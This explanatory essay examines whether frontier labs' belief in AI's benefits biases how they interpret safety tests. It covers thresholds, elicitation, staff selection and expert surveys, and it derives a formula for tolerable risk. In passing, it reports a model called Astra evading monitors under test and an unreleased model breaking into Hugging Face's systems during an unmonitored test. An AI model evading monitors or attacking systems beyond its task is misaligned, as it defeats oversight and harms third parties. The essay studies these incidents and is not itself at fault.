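# How belief in AI's benefits may lead developers to read safety tests as reassuring

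## Where could belief in AI's benefits enter a safety test?

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. Before releasing a new model, they test whether it could help someone do severe harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. The labs design and run many of these tests themselves. They also interpret the results and decide whether to release the model.

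Many of the people who make those decisions expect AI to bring very large benefits, such as cures for diseases and much faster science. To them, releasing a model later means losing some of those benefits. This expectation might lead a lab to require less of a model before release, or to give it the benefit of the doubt when its test results are mixed. It is hard to establish whether this happens, because hardly anyone has studied AI testers directly. Most of the argument is inferred from psychology, the labs' own documents and the record of other industries.

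### From a named danger to a release

A lab sets out its procedure in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers it tests for and how it responds to the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy. Labs use different terms, but their procedures are much the same.

A safety test starts with naming a danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to tracking a danger closely if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the model to the harm, and the company must be able to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must also be something people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be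 either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI found that three areas met these criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research.

Next the lab sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it says stronger safeguards are needed. OpenAI has two per area, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help than 2021's tools did in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The nearest equivalent in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is reached when a model can "significantly help" people who have, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological or chemical weapon.

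The dangerous-capability tests come next, and they check whether the model could do something that would enable severe harm. Some are quick and automatic. OpenAI runs these on every model its framework covers and decides in advance what score would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. Others are slow and expensive, such as trials with human volunteers or work in a real laboratory. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of the smaller trials. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude, Anthropic's model, with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

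Finally, people read the results and decide. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which leadership can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision in most cases. A conclusion that a model has not reached a threshold is a rule-out. The public learns of the reasoning mainly from the system card, a test report that the lab publishes with the model. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it makes its case about how much catastrophic risk its models pose.

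Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the argument shifts from what the model can do to whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company can still release it. This happened with OpenAI's model Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. In further tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that the model was over the threshold. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, which it now considered sufficient, and it released the model two days later.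 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day of the release, reports a remaining weakness, which is that Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers pushed it to.

### Why the results are often ambiguous

The evidence on Astra was eventually clear, at least about its abilities. In many other cases the test results are ambiguous, so developers can neither confidently rule out danger nor confidently conclude that it exists. The best-documented example comes from biology.

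The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the most common quick tests for biological risk, is a set of questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure and how to fix it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes the test's creators as saying that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions within their own specialities. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that Claude went from below the expert level to comfortably above it within a year. While models scored below the experts, their low scores were a decent argument that they were safe. Scores above the expert level can't support that argument, but they don't prove that the models are dangerous, because making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and hands-on skill, which written questions don't measure.

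Anthropic (2026) called this position a "zone of ambiguity" when it announced the third version of its policy in February. Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not make a strong case that the risk was high either. The company had looked for better evidence and supported an extensive wet-lab trial (one with physical bench work). The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

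Small trials also give imprecise results. Suppose graders score bioweapon plans out of 100, and scores within each group typically vary by about 20 points (one standard deviation). With nine people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is also about 20 points either way. If the group with the AI model scores 10 points higher, that result is as consistent with the model being no help as with it being a great help.

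Another such area, besides biology, is the automation of AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded, partly from a survey of its own staff, that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for this capability. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) conceded that confidently ruling out such capabilities was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

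Labs do not always resolve such doubts in their own favour. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stricter safeguards because the model might help novices make bioweapons. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called this the first real test of the company's policy. Anthropic says it generally applies safeguards under uncertainty. This suggests that a lab can believe in AI's benefits and still act on safety concerns. But Anthropic says these safeguards came at reasonable cost, and it still launched the model. Caution is much harder when it means holding a model back, and belief in the benefits should matter most in those cases, if it matters at all.

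### Four places where belief could act

Developers read a safety test as reassuring when they interpret ambiguous evidence as showing that a model is safe enough. Belief in AI's benefits could contribute to this interpretation at four points in the testing process, two of which come before anyone has looked at a result.

Belief in AI's benefits could affect where a lab sets its thresholds, because words like "significantly" and "meaningful" leave room for choice and labs revise their thresholds over time. The changelog in Anthropic's policy has several examples. In October 2024, the company decided that an early level of a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently should no longer trigger stronger safeguards, only more testing. In July 2026, it decided that its threshold for AI research would not be crossed if AI tools sped up the work dramatically but other factors kept overall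 progress constant. Both changes narrowed what counts as crossing a threshold, and Anthropic gave a reason for each. Other revisions went the opposite way. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced a tier of levels below its existing ones. An outsider can therefore learn little from the fact that a lab moved a threshold, and more from which direction it moved and how close the lab's newest model was to it at the time.

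Belief in AI's benefits could also affect how hard testers try to find what a model can do. A model often has abilities that do not appear at the first attempt, and drawing them out is called elicitation. For example, testers can let the model reason step by step, or give it many tries and keep the best. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. OpenAI tests versions of its models that rarely refuse, with the best available tools, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers can always try something else, so somebody has to decide when to stop. A tester who already expects the model to be harmless may be inclined to stop after a low score and keep checking after a high one. This is a guess, and nothing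 in the frameworks shows it happening, but readers could not detect it from the published score.

Belief in AI's benefits could also affect how developers interpret mixed results. OpenAI's advisory group uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed it, or needs more research. Google DeepMind likewise acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Belief could influence these judgments without anyone misreporting results, by affecting which doubts people pursue. Most high scores have some possible innocent explanation. Astra got 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but it might have seen the answers in its training data. OpenAI could have discounted the score for that reason. Instead it built a new test from recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor.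 A lab that investigates alarming results this carefully but accepts comforting ones at face value will tend to reach reassuring conclusions, even if each decision looks reasonable.

The last place this belief could enter is the burden of proof, which may decide the outcome when a test result is ambiguous. An ambiguous result holds up a release if the lab must show that the model is safe, but not if someone else must show that it is dangerous. Practice varies. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if a model stays below preset scores on quick tests, the advisory group may conclude that the model has not reached the threshold and recommend no further action. In 2024, Anthropic switched from preset tests to requiring an affirmative case that a model was well short of its thresholds. Its 2026 policy recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety, but Anthropic says that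 it cannot commit to the full set of recommendations on its own. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an "aspirational north star".

### Judging a probability and accepting it

At any of these points, belief in AI's benefits could change how probable danger seems, or it could leave that estimate unchanged and change what probability of danger seems acceptable.

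Suppose a fair reading of the evidence on a new model puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 100, and the committee deciding on release would normally accept no more than 1 in 200. It should then hold the model back. One member, who is very hopeful about what the model will do for medicine, reads the results as showing a chance of only 1 in 500 and votes for release. Her colleague correctly reads the chance as 1 in 100, but he also votes for release because he thinks the medical benefits are worth a risk of up to 1 in 50.

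She has made a mistake, because the number of lives a model might save is not evidence about whether it can help a novice culture a virus. If anything, a large expected benefit should make her more worried, since much of the same biological skill serves both purposes, and someone who expects a model to transform medicine has reason to expect it to be dangerous too. Her colleague has raised his tolerated probability, p*, which is not a factual mistake. p* is the highest probability of danger at which release still looks worthwhile, and it rises with the benefit a person expects. One can object that he overrates the benefit, or that the choice is not his to make on behalf of everyone exposed to the risk. More tests of the model's dangerous abilities would not answer either objection, because he is making a judgement about values.

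On paper, the labs distinguish between estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it. Google DeepMind does these in separate steps, although it also describes its mitigations as "balancing safety with innovation". Anthropic requires each risk report to assess the risk and then explain whether the benefits justify it. But its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide both whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about it. When a lab announces that a risk is acceptably low, outsiders usually cannot tell how much of that conclusion reflects the lab's estimate of the risk and how much reflects its willingness to accept it.

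Even a clearly reassuring reading may not come from belief in AI's benefits. Staff who own shares in the company have a financial reason to want its products released. Anthropic seems to take that motive seriously, since it bars anyone with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its risk reports externally. Competition is another motive, and the labs openly acknowledge it in their rules. If Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it promises to delay its most advanced models until it has a strong argument that they are safe, but it makes no such unconditional promise if rivals are close. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards, within limits, if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. Sometimes a reassuring reading is also correct, as it was during the years when models could not do very much.

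The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a misjudgement. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model, not Astra, broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that OpenAI was not monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. This was a factual error in the reassuring direction. High hopes for AI might have contributed to it. So might haste, a forecast that was sensible on the evidence available at the time, or the cost of monitoring, which adds about 20% to computing costs under the system OpenAI has since made mandatory for its most capable training runs.

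## What do the leaders and staff of AI labs expect from AI?

High hopes for AI can only have contributed to OpenAI's misjudgement before the Hugging Face breach if the people involved held such hopes. The leaders of the frontier labs have described their own high hopes in essays and interviews, often with figures and dates. Outsiders know much less about what the staff expect, and almost nothing about what the testers expect.

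### What the leaders have promised

The most detailed forecast is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It describes how the world might look with powerful AI "if everything goes right". Powerful AI is his term for roughly what others call artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. His version would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could work unsupervised for weeks. Millions of copies would run at once, each 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

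The blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes Amodei's main prediction, which is that such AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. If he is right, each year that powerful AI is delayed puts off about ten years' worth of medical progress at the ordinary pace.

Amodei bases his factor of ten on where progress in biology comes from. He thinks there is about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR or mRNA vaccines, and that together these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the progress. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries also could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He concludes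 that a much larger number of talented researchers, human or artificial, could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

He admits that this is an educated guess and that all of it "could very easily be wrong". He also lists things that intelligence can't speed up. Cells grow at their own speed, many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and human trials often take years.

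In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says he thinks the rules for clinical trials cause some unnecessary delay in medicine. A drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, he notes, partly because regulators assume that most candidates won't work. If AI makes the candidates much better, he argues, regulators should be ready to approve them faster and should avoid "excessive skepticism". In the same essay, he calls for stricter regulation of AI itself, including compulsory outside testing of the most advanced models and a government power to block their release, as with aircraft.

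His argument about medicine shows how optimism can reduce the evidence required without anyone making a mistake. If most new drugs are going to work, a regulator needs less evidence about each one. But this reasoning only helps someone who already accepts the forecast. A tester who expected new AI models to be safe could also ask for less evidence about each one, and would be right only if there were good grounds for that expectation.

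Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made broader promises and explained less about how they would come true. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, might be "a few thousand days" away, and that achievements like fixing the climate would eventually become commonplace. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he raised the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year, or even a month, on the condition that developers first solve the alignment problem of getting AI to act reliably on what people want. He came closest to specifying the harm of delay in *Abundant Intelligence* (2025), where he suggested that ten gigawatts of computing power might be enough to cure cancer or to tutor every student on Earth, and that people would have to choose between the two if there were too little computing power. This is an argument for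 building data centres quickly, but it doesn't follow that safety tests should be quick as well.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the American programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to end all disease, perhaps within a decade or so. But he told *The Guardian* a few months later that he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and use it for more scientific work first.

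Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" in a July 2025 essay that also acknowledged new safety concerns. In a podcast that September, he said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk for Meta.

All these leaders expect enormous benefits from AI, but they disagree about how fast to develop it. Their figures are for AI as a whole, not for any one model. Delaying one model's release by two months would not delay a cure for cancer by two months, because rivals keep working and the lab's own researchers can often use the model in the meantime. Anyone who treats all of AI's expected benefits as at stake in one delayed release overestimates the harm of delay, though nobody has shown that release committees do this.

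Amodei has paired his hopes with warnings for years. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI might be only one or two years away and would create serious dangers, including AI systems that pursue hostile goals of their own and people who use AI to kill on a large scale. He still called the odds good if people acted carefully, and expected a "hugely better world" afterwards. He thought much more drastic government action should wait for stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Eight months later he decided he had seen enough to ask for a slowdown.

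### The calls to slow down in September 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, began with AI's benefits. Amodei still believed that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He felt the urgency personally because his father had died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. No other leader of a frontier lab has come so close to counting the lives lost to delay. Amodei then argued that AI companies must slow down.

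His first reason was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. His second was the breach of Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

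In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in a pause because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He later thought that researchers could learn a great deal from newer models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each lab would give a team of outside evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. Labs would keep training new models throughout, but would spend more time making them safe.

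*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that several of Amodei's rivals supported him the same day. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has its own AI lab, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed early in the afternoon. Hassabis said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

Others disagreed, and *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collects their objections. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the labs most of their chips and would presumably sell fewer if they slowed down. He said that market forces were already sufficient and that no new laws were needed. Zuckerberg thought that each lab had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely at its own pace. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, warned that a slowdown would let adversaries catch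 up. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of China's.

Sacks also suspected the labs' motives. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know the plan was a bid for "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Critics of the industry had similar suspicions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that Anthropic's chief executive was the wrong person to set the pace, even if his concern was genuine, because the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), that the companies seemed to be seeking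 public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of future catastrophe distracted from harms that AI was already causing, for instance in war.

These suspicions make it harder to learn what the leaders believe, and they apply to the promises as much as to the warnings. A company about to sell shares gains from talk of abundance. It may also gain from talk of danger, if this makes its product sound powerful and its managers responsible. Amodei explained in 2024 that he had said little about AI's benefits partly because AI companies that dwell on them can come across as propagandists.

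Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, and a spokesperson said that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic had begun working with evaluators who had employee-like access. A company that only wanted good publicity could have published the essay and done nothing more. But outsiders cannot tell how much the companies gave up by taking any of these steps, and a company may also postpone going public because investors are nervous.

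If the leaders mean what they say, the events of September suggest that people who believe in abundance do not always want speed. Amodei's hopes for medicine had hardly changed since 2024, but he changed his mind about the pace because he had come to see more danger. High hopes can be a reason for caution, because someone who expects a wonderful future has more to lose from a catastrophe that would prevent it. Amodei already held this view in 2024, when he called the risks "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future.

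An executive can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still hope that his own company's next model passes a particular safety test, so he may still be biased when he reads the result. A company loses less by slowing down with its competitors than by holding back a model alone, and Amodei recommends coordination partly because labs would not have to sacrifice their commercial advantage.

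Amodei's hopes also depend on his belief, stated in his November essay, that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. He called stopping AI development both infeasible and undesirable, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. He adds that Amodei has to take this position because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier AI to show others how to do it responsibly.

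The belief that careful people can handle the risks may affect how developers read safety tests more than any forecast about cancer does. Someone who is sure of this can readily assume that the team will fix whatever problem a worrying result reveals. This is only a conjecture, but it would explain how someone could write at length about catastrophe and still read his own lab's results as reassuring.

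### How a vision could select the staff

The staff who design, run and write up the tests may share their leaders' expectations even if nobody persuaded them. Self-selection, in which people with certain beliefs choose to join or stay in an organisation, could be enough to produce this agreement.

Suppose that 1,000 people are qualified to work at a lab, and half of them think that AI will bring enormous benefits. The lab's chief executive publishes an essay saying so. This appeals to the believers, and 30% of them apply, compared with 10% of the doubters. That makes 150 believers and 50 doubters, so 75% of the applicants are believers. The interviewers tend to prefer people who share their views, and they hire one in five of the believers but one in ten of the doubters. The lab now has 30 believers and five doubters, or 86% believers. After a few years, five believers and two doubters have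 left, and believers make up 89% of the staff, compared with half of the people the lab could have hired. Nobody has changed their mind or been dishonest, and no single step looks extreme.

The numbers are made up, but the steps come from the psychologist Benjamin Schneider's *The People Make the Place* (1987), which calls them attraction, selection and attrition. Schneider argued that the founder's goals start the process and that an organisation's members become more alike over time. He thought this was pleasant for the members but dangerous for the organisation, which might fail to notice that its surroundings had changed. He and his colleagues later checked one part of the theory with personality tests from about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations. Managers in the same organisation resembled one another more than chance would predict. But the study measured personality, and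 people with similar personalities can disagree completely about AI.

The economist Eric Van den Steen's *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision* (2005) models a situation closer to that of AI labs. It assumes that people disagree about which course of action will succeed, and that each sincerely trusts their own judgement. A manager decides whether an employee's project goes ahead. An employee who agrees with the manager about what will work can expect approval, so she works harder and enjoys the job more. One who disagrees can expect her projects to be rejected. A manager with strong, well-known views will therefore attract people who share them, even if other firms pay the same. This often helps a firm, since people who agree are better motivated and find it easier to coordinate, but the manager's views attract and motivate people in the same way even if those views are wrong.

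Another of Van den Steen's papers, *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004), explains why people who choose their own projects tend to be too hopeful about them. Suppose several projects each have a 50% chance of success, and a person's estimate for each one is equally likely to be 30% or 70%. People choose the project that looks best to them, which is more likely to be one they have overrated. With two projects to choose from, the average estimate for the chosen one is 60%. With five, it is almost 69%. The chance of success is still 50%, so the more options people have, the more overoptimistic they will be about the one they pick. In Van den Steen's model, they don't correct for this because they take their own estimates to be right.

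In AI, this argument applies to safety plans at least as much as to benefits. Researchers who could have worked at a university, a government institute or any of several labs will tend to join the place whose approach they overrate, and founders will tend to choose a strategy they overrate. So even a lab full of people who worry about AI could be too confident in its own approach to safety.

Evidence from the labs fits some of this. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many of them joined because it was known for some responsible practice. So a public vision attracts people, but here they were people who cared about caution, and they might be harder to reassure than the average engineer. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic looks for cultural fit, so candidates who want the job have a reason to praise its responsible practices whether or not those practices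 attracted them. If he is right, Anthropic selects for certain views, or at least for a willingness to express them.

When the more worried staff leave a lab, the average view among those who remain also shifts towards confidence. A group of people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned and complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and called for a pause in AI development.

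Coxon's case also shows that the process is incomplete, since some frightened people evidently stay and can say so. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that important members of staff who were still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Altman and other leaders of OpenAI had also expressed alarm only days earlier, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

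A few well-known resignations are weak evidence. People often leave fast-growing companies for other jobs or because they have made enough money, and they rarely publish a statement about it. Testing the theory would require asking staff about their expectations when they join, then comparing those who leave with those who stay. No lab appears to have published such a comparison. The theory is plausible and consistent with the known cases, but it remains untested at AI labs.

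### What surveys of AI experts can and can't tell us

Without such data, the nearest substitute is a survey of AI experts in general. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares the views of 1,013 experts and 5,410 American adults, surveyed between August and October 2024. Pew found the experts through the programmes of 21 AI conferences. Of these experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the same study, reports that 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among the public, 11% were more excited and 51% more concerned.

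Researchers at University College London found a similar gap in a larger, international survey in the summer of 2024 (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 replies, about one for every 23 invitations. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 54% of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% saw more risks. In a British survey of the public, 28% saw more risks.

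People who work on AI are more likely than the public to expect good things from it, but the surveys don't show why. Hopeful people may enter the field, people in the field may become hopeful, or they may know more about AI than the public does. Despite their optimism, only 29% of these researchers wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, while four in ten did not.

Comparing experts in industry with those at universities gives slightly more direct evidence about people at the labs. If companies attract people who believe in AI's benefits, or lead their staff to believe in them, experts in industry should be more hopeful. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers in 2023 how good or bad the long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task would be. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential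 Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts how soon humanity should build AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Survey | Question | Industry | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Little or no confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 39% | 60% |
| Grace and colleagues | Median probability of an "extremely good" long-run outcome | 12.75% | 10% |
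| Grace and colleagues | Median probability of human extinction caused by AI | 5% | 5% |
| Field | Wants AGI as fast as possible | 36% | 23% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Worries most about hype | 7% | 4% |

The gap in Pew's survey is by far the most solid of these, and it concerns trust in companies. Trust is relevant because someone who reviews a colleague's tests has to decide how much to trust them. But people in industry may trust companies more because they have seen how companies work, because they like their employers, or because people who distrusted companies have left.

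The difference in hopes is much smaller. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, industry researchers gave slightly higher odds of a wonderful outcome than academics did, but the two groups' median estimates of the chance of extinction were the same. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry, which would be surprising if they accepted their employers' vision uncritically.

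Field's gap looks larger but is hardly evidence, because his industry group had only 18 members. His percentages for them fit 14 answers, which would make the 36% who wanted AGI as fast as possible just five people. The same group disagreed more strongly than the academics did with the statement that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. The clearest contrast is between both groups and the ten safety researchers he surveyed, three-quarters of whom wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon". On a scale from 1 to 5, the safety researchers' average agreement that experts overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57, compared with 3.57 in industry and 3.27 at universities. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme on AI safety, so they too are a self-selected group, but one that leans towards worry. If labs recruit their testers from people like these, the testers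 may be considerably more cautious than their colleagues.

Testers may also be less confident than their chief executives because they work more closely with the technology. O'Donovan and colleagues cite research in the sociology of technology which predicts that the people closest to a technology will be more uncertain about it than people one step removed. They believe their own results support this, but the support is indirect because they did not survey the leaders of AI companies for comparison. If the prediction holds inside a lab, doubt would be greatest among the people who run the tests and would decrease up the hierarchy to those who decide on the release.

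Surveys of AI experts are limited evidence of what people who test models at frontier labs think. Pew counts a conference speaker who works for a bank as industry, and three-quarters of the London sample worked at universities or research organisations. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the views of 272 specialists in AI risk, but only nine were from frontier AI companies. Most of the figures also date from 2023 and 2024, before the advances that alarmed Amodei. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

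The largest public record of what lab staff think is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition published in July 2026 in which employees of frontier companies asked the American government to help develop the means to deliberately slow automated AI research. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 initial signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. The total later reached 1,171. The signatories include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

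More than a thousand people at these companies signed a petition saying that AI could create a "dramatically better future" and warning of a real risk that it would get beyond human control. We can't tell from the signatures how common these views are, because the companies employ many times that number of people, and those who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the statement, or preferred to keep quiet. The petition also asked only for the option of slowing down, which is easier to support than an actual delay to one's own project.

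Surveys of AI researchers also find high hopes for AI alongside serious concern about its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues mention a study of 2,352 AI scientists in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high benefits and high risks. In their own sample, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as fast as possible. They were also more likely to name extinction or loss of control as their greatest worry, though few did (5%, against 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable). Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about these questions gave higher median odds of an extremely good outcome (15%, against 10% among those who had thought less) and higher odds of extinction (9% against 5%).

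A tester who expects AI to cure cancer may also think it dangerous. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and calls this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. To predict how people at a lab will read an ambiguous test result, one would therefore have to know how much danger they expect from AI and how far they trust their own lab to deal with it, as well as what benefits they hope for.

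## When does a larger expected benefit justify accepting more risk?

Someone who hopes for large benefits from AI may reasonably accept some risk to get them sooner. Doctors prescribe drugs that occasionally kill a patient because those drugs save many more. A lab can reason the same way about a model without being biased, if it weighs the right benefits against the right losses. A short calculation shows how much large benefits can change the tolerated probability, p*.

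### Deriving the tolerated probability

Suppose a lab has finished a model and can release it now or hold it back for t months. The lab thinks there is a probability p that releasing it now would cause a catastrophe. For simplicity, assume the delay is long enough for the lab to remove the danger completely.

Let p be the probability that releasing the model now leads to a catastrophe, and let b be the benefit the model brings each month. If nothing goes wrong, releasing now gives the world t extra months of benefits, worth bt. A catastrophe would cause direct harm D, such as deaths and destroyed property. It would also destroy T months of later benefits from AI, because people in a ruined world could not enjoy them, so the total loss would be D + bT.

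Releasing now is worthwhile, on average, if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

(1 − p)bt > p(D + bT)

Moving everything that contains p to one side gives bt > p(bt + D + bT), so the highest probability at which release still looks worthwhile is

p* = bt / (bt + D + bT)

This example measures benefits and harm in billions of dollars. The delay is three months, the direct harm is 1,000 (a trillion dollars), and a catastrophe destroys 600 months (50 years) of future benefits.

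| Benefit per month (b) | p* if the lost future is left out | p* if the lost future is counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.19% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 0.43% |
| 100 | 23% | 0.49% |

Suppose a lab expects benefits of $100 billion a month and leaves out of its calculation the future that a catastrophe would destroy. It would release the model even if the chance of catastrophe were more than one in five, which is about 77 times the risk it would accept for benefits of $1 billion a month. For a lab that counts the lost future, the same increase in benefits raises the acceptable risk only 2.6 times, and that risk stays below half a per cent.

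Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by b gives p* = t / (t + T + D/b). As the benefits grow, D/b shrinks towards zero and p* approaches t / (t + T), which here is 3/603, or about 0.5%. However large the benefits are, p* can't exceed this limit, because a more valuable model increases the loss from a three-month delay and the loss of the next 50 years (600 months) of benefits in the same proportion.

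Great benefits therefore justify much more risk only if one ignores what a catastrophe would destroy. A lab can also set a limit on risk without an accurate forecast of AI's benefits. If one executive thinks a model is worth $10 billion a month and another thinks it is worth $100 billion, the probabilities of catastrophe they would tolerate are still close, at 0.43% and 0.49%.

### What changes if the assumptions are wrong

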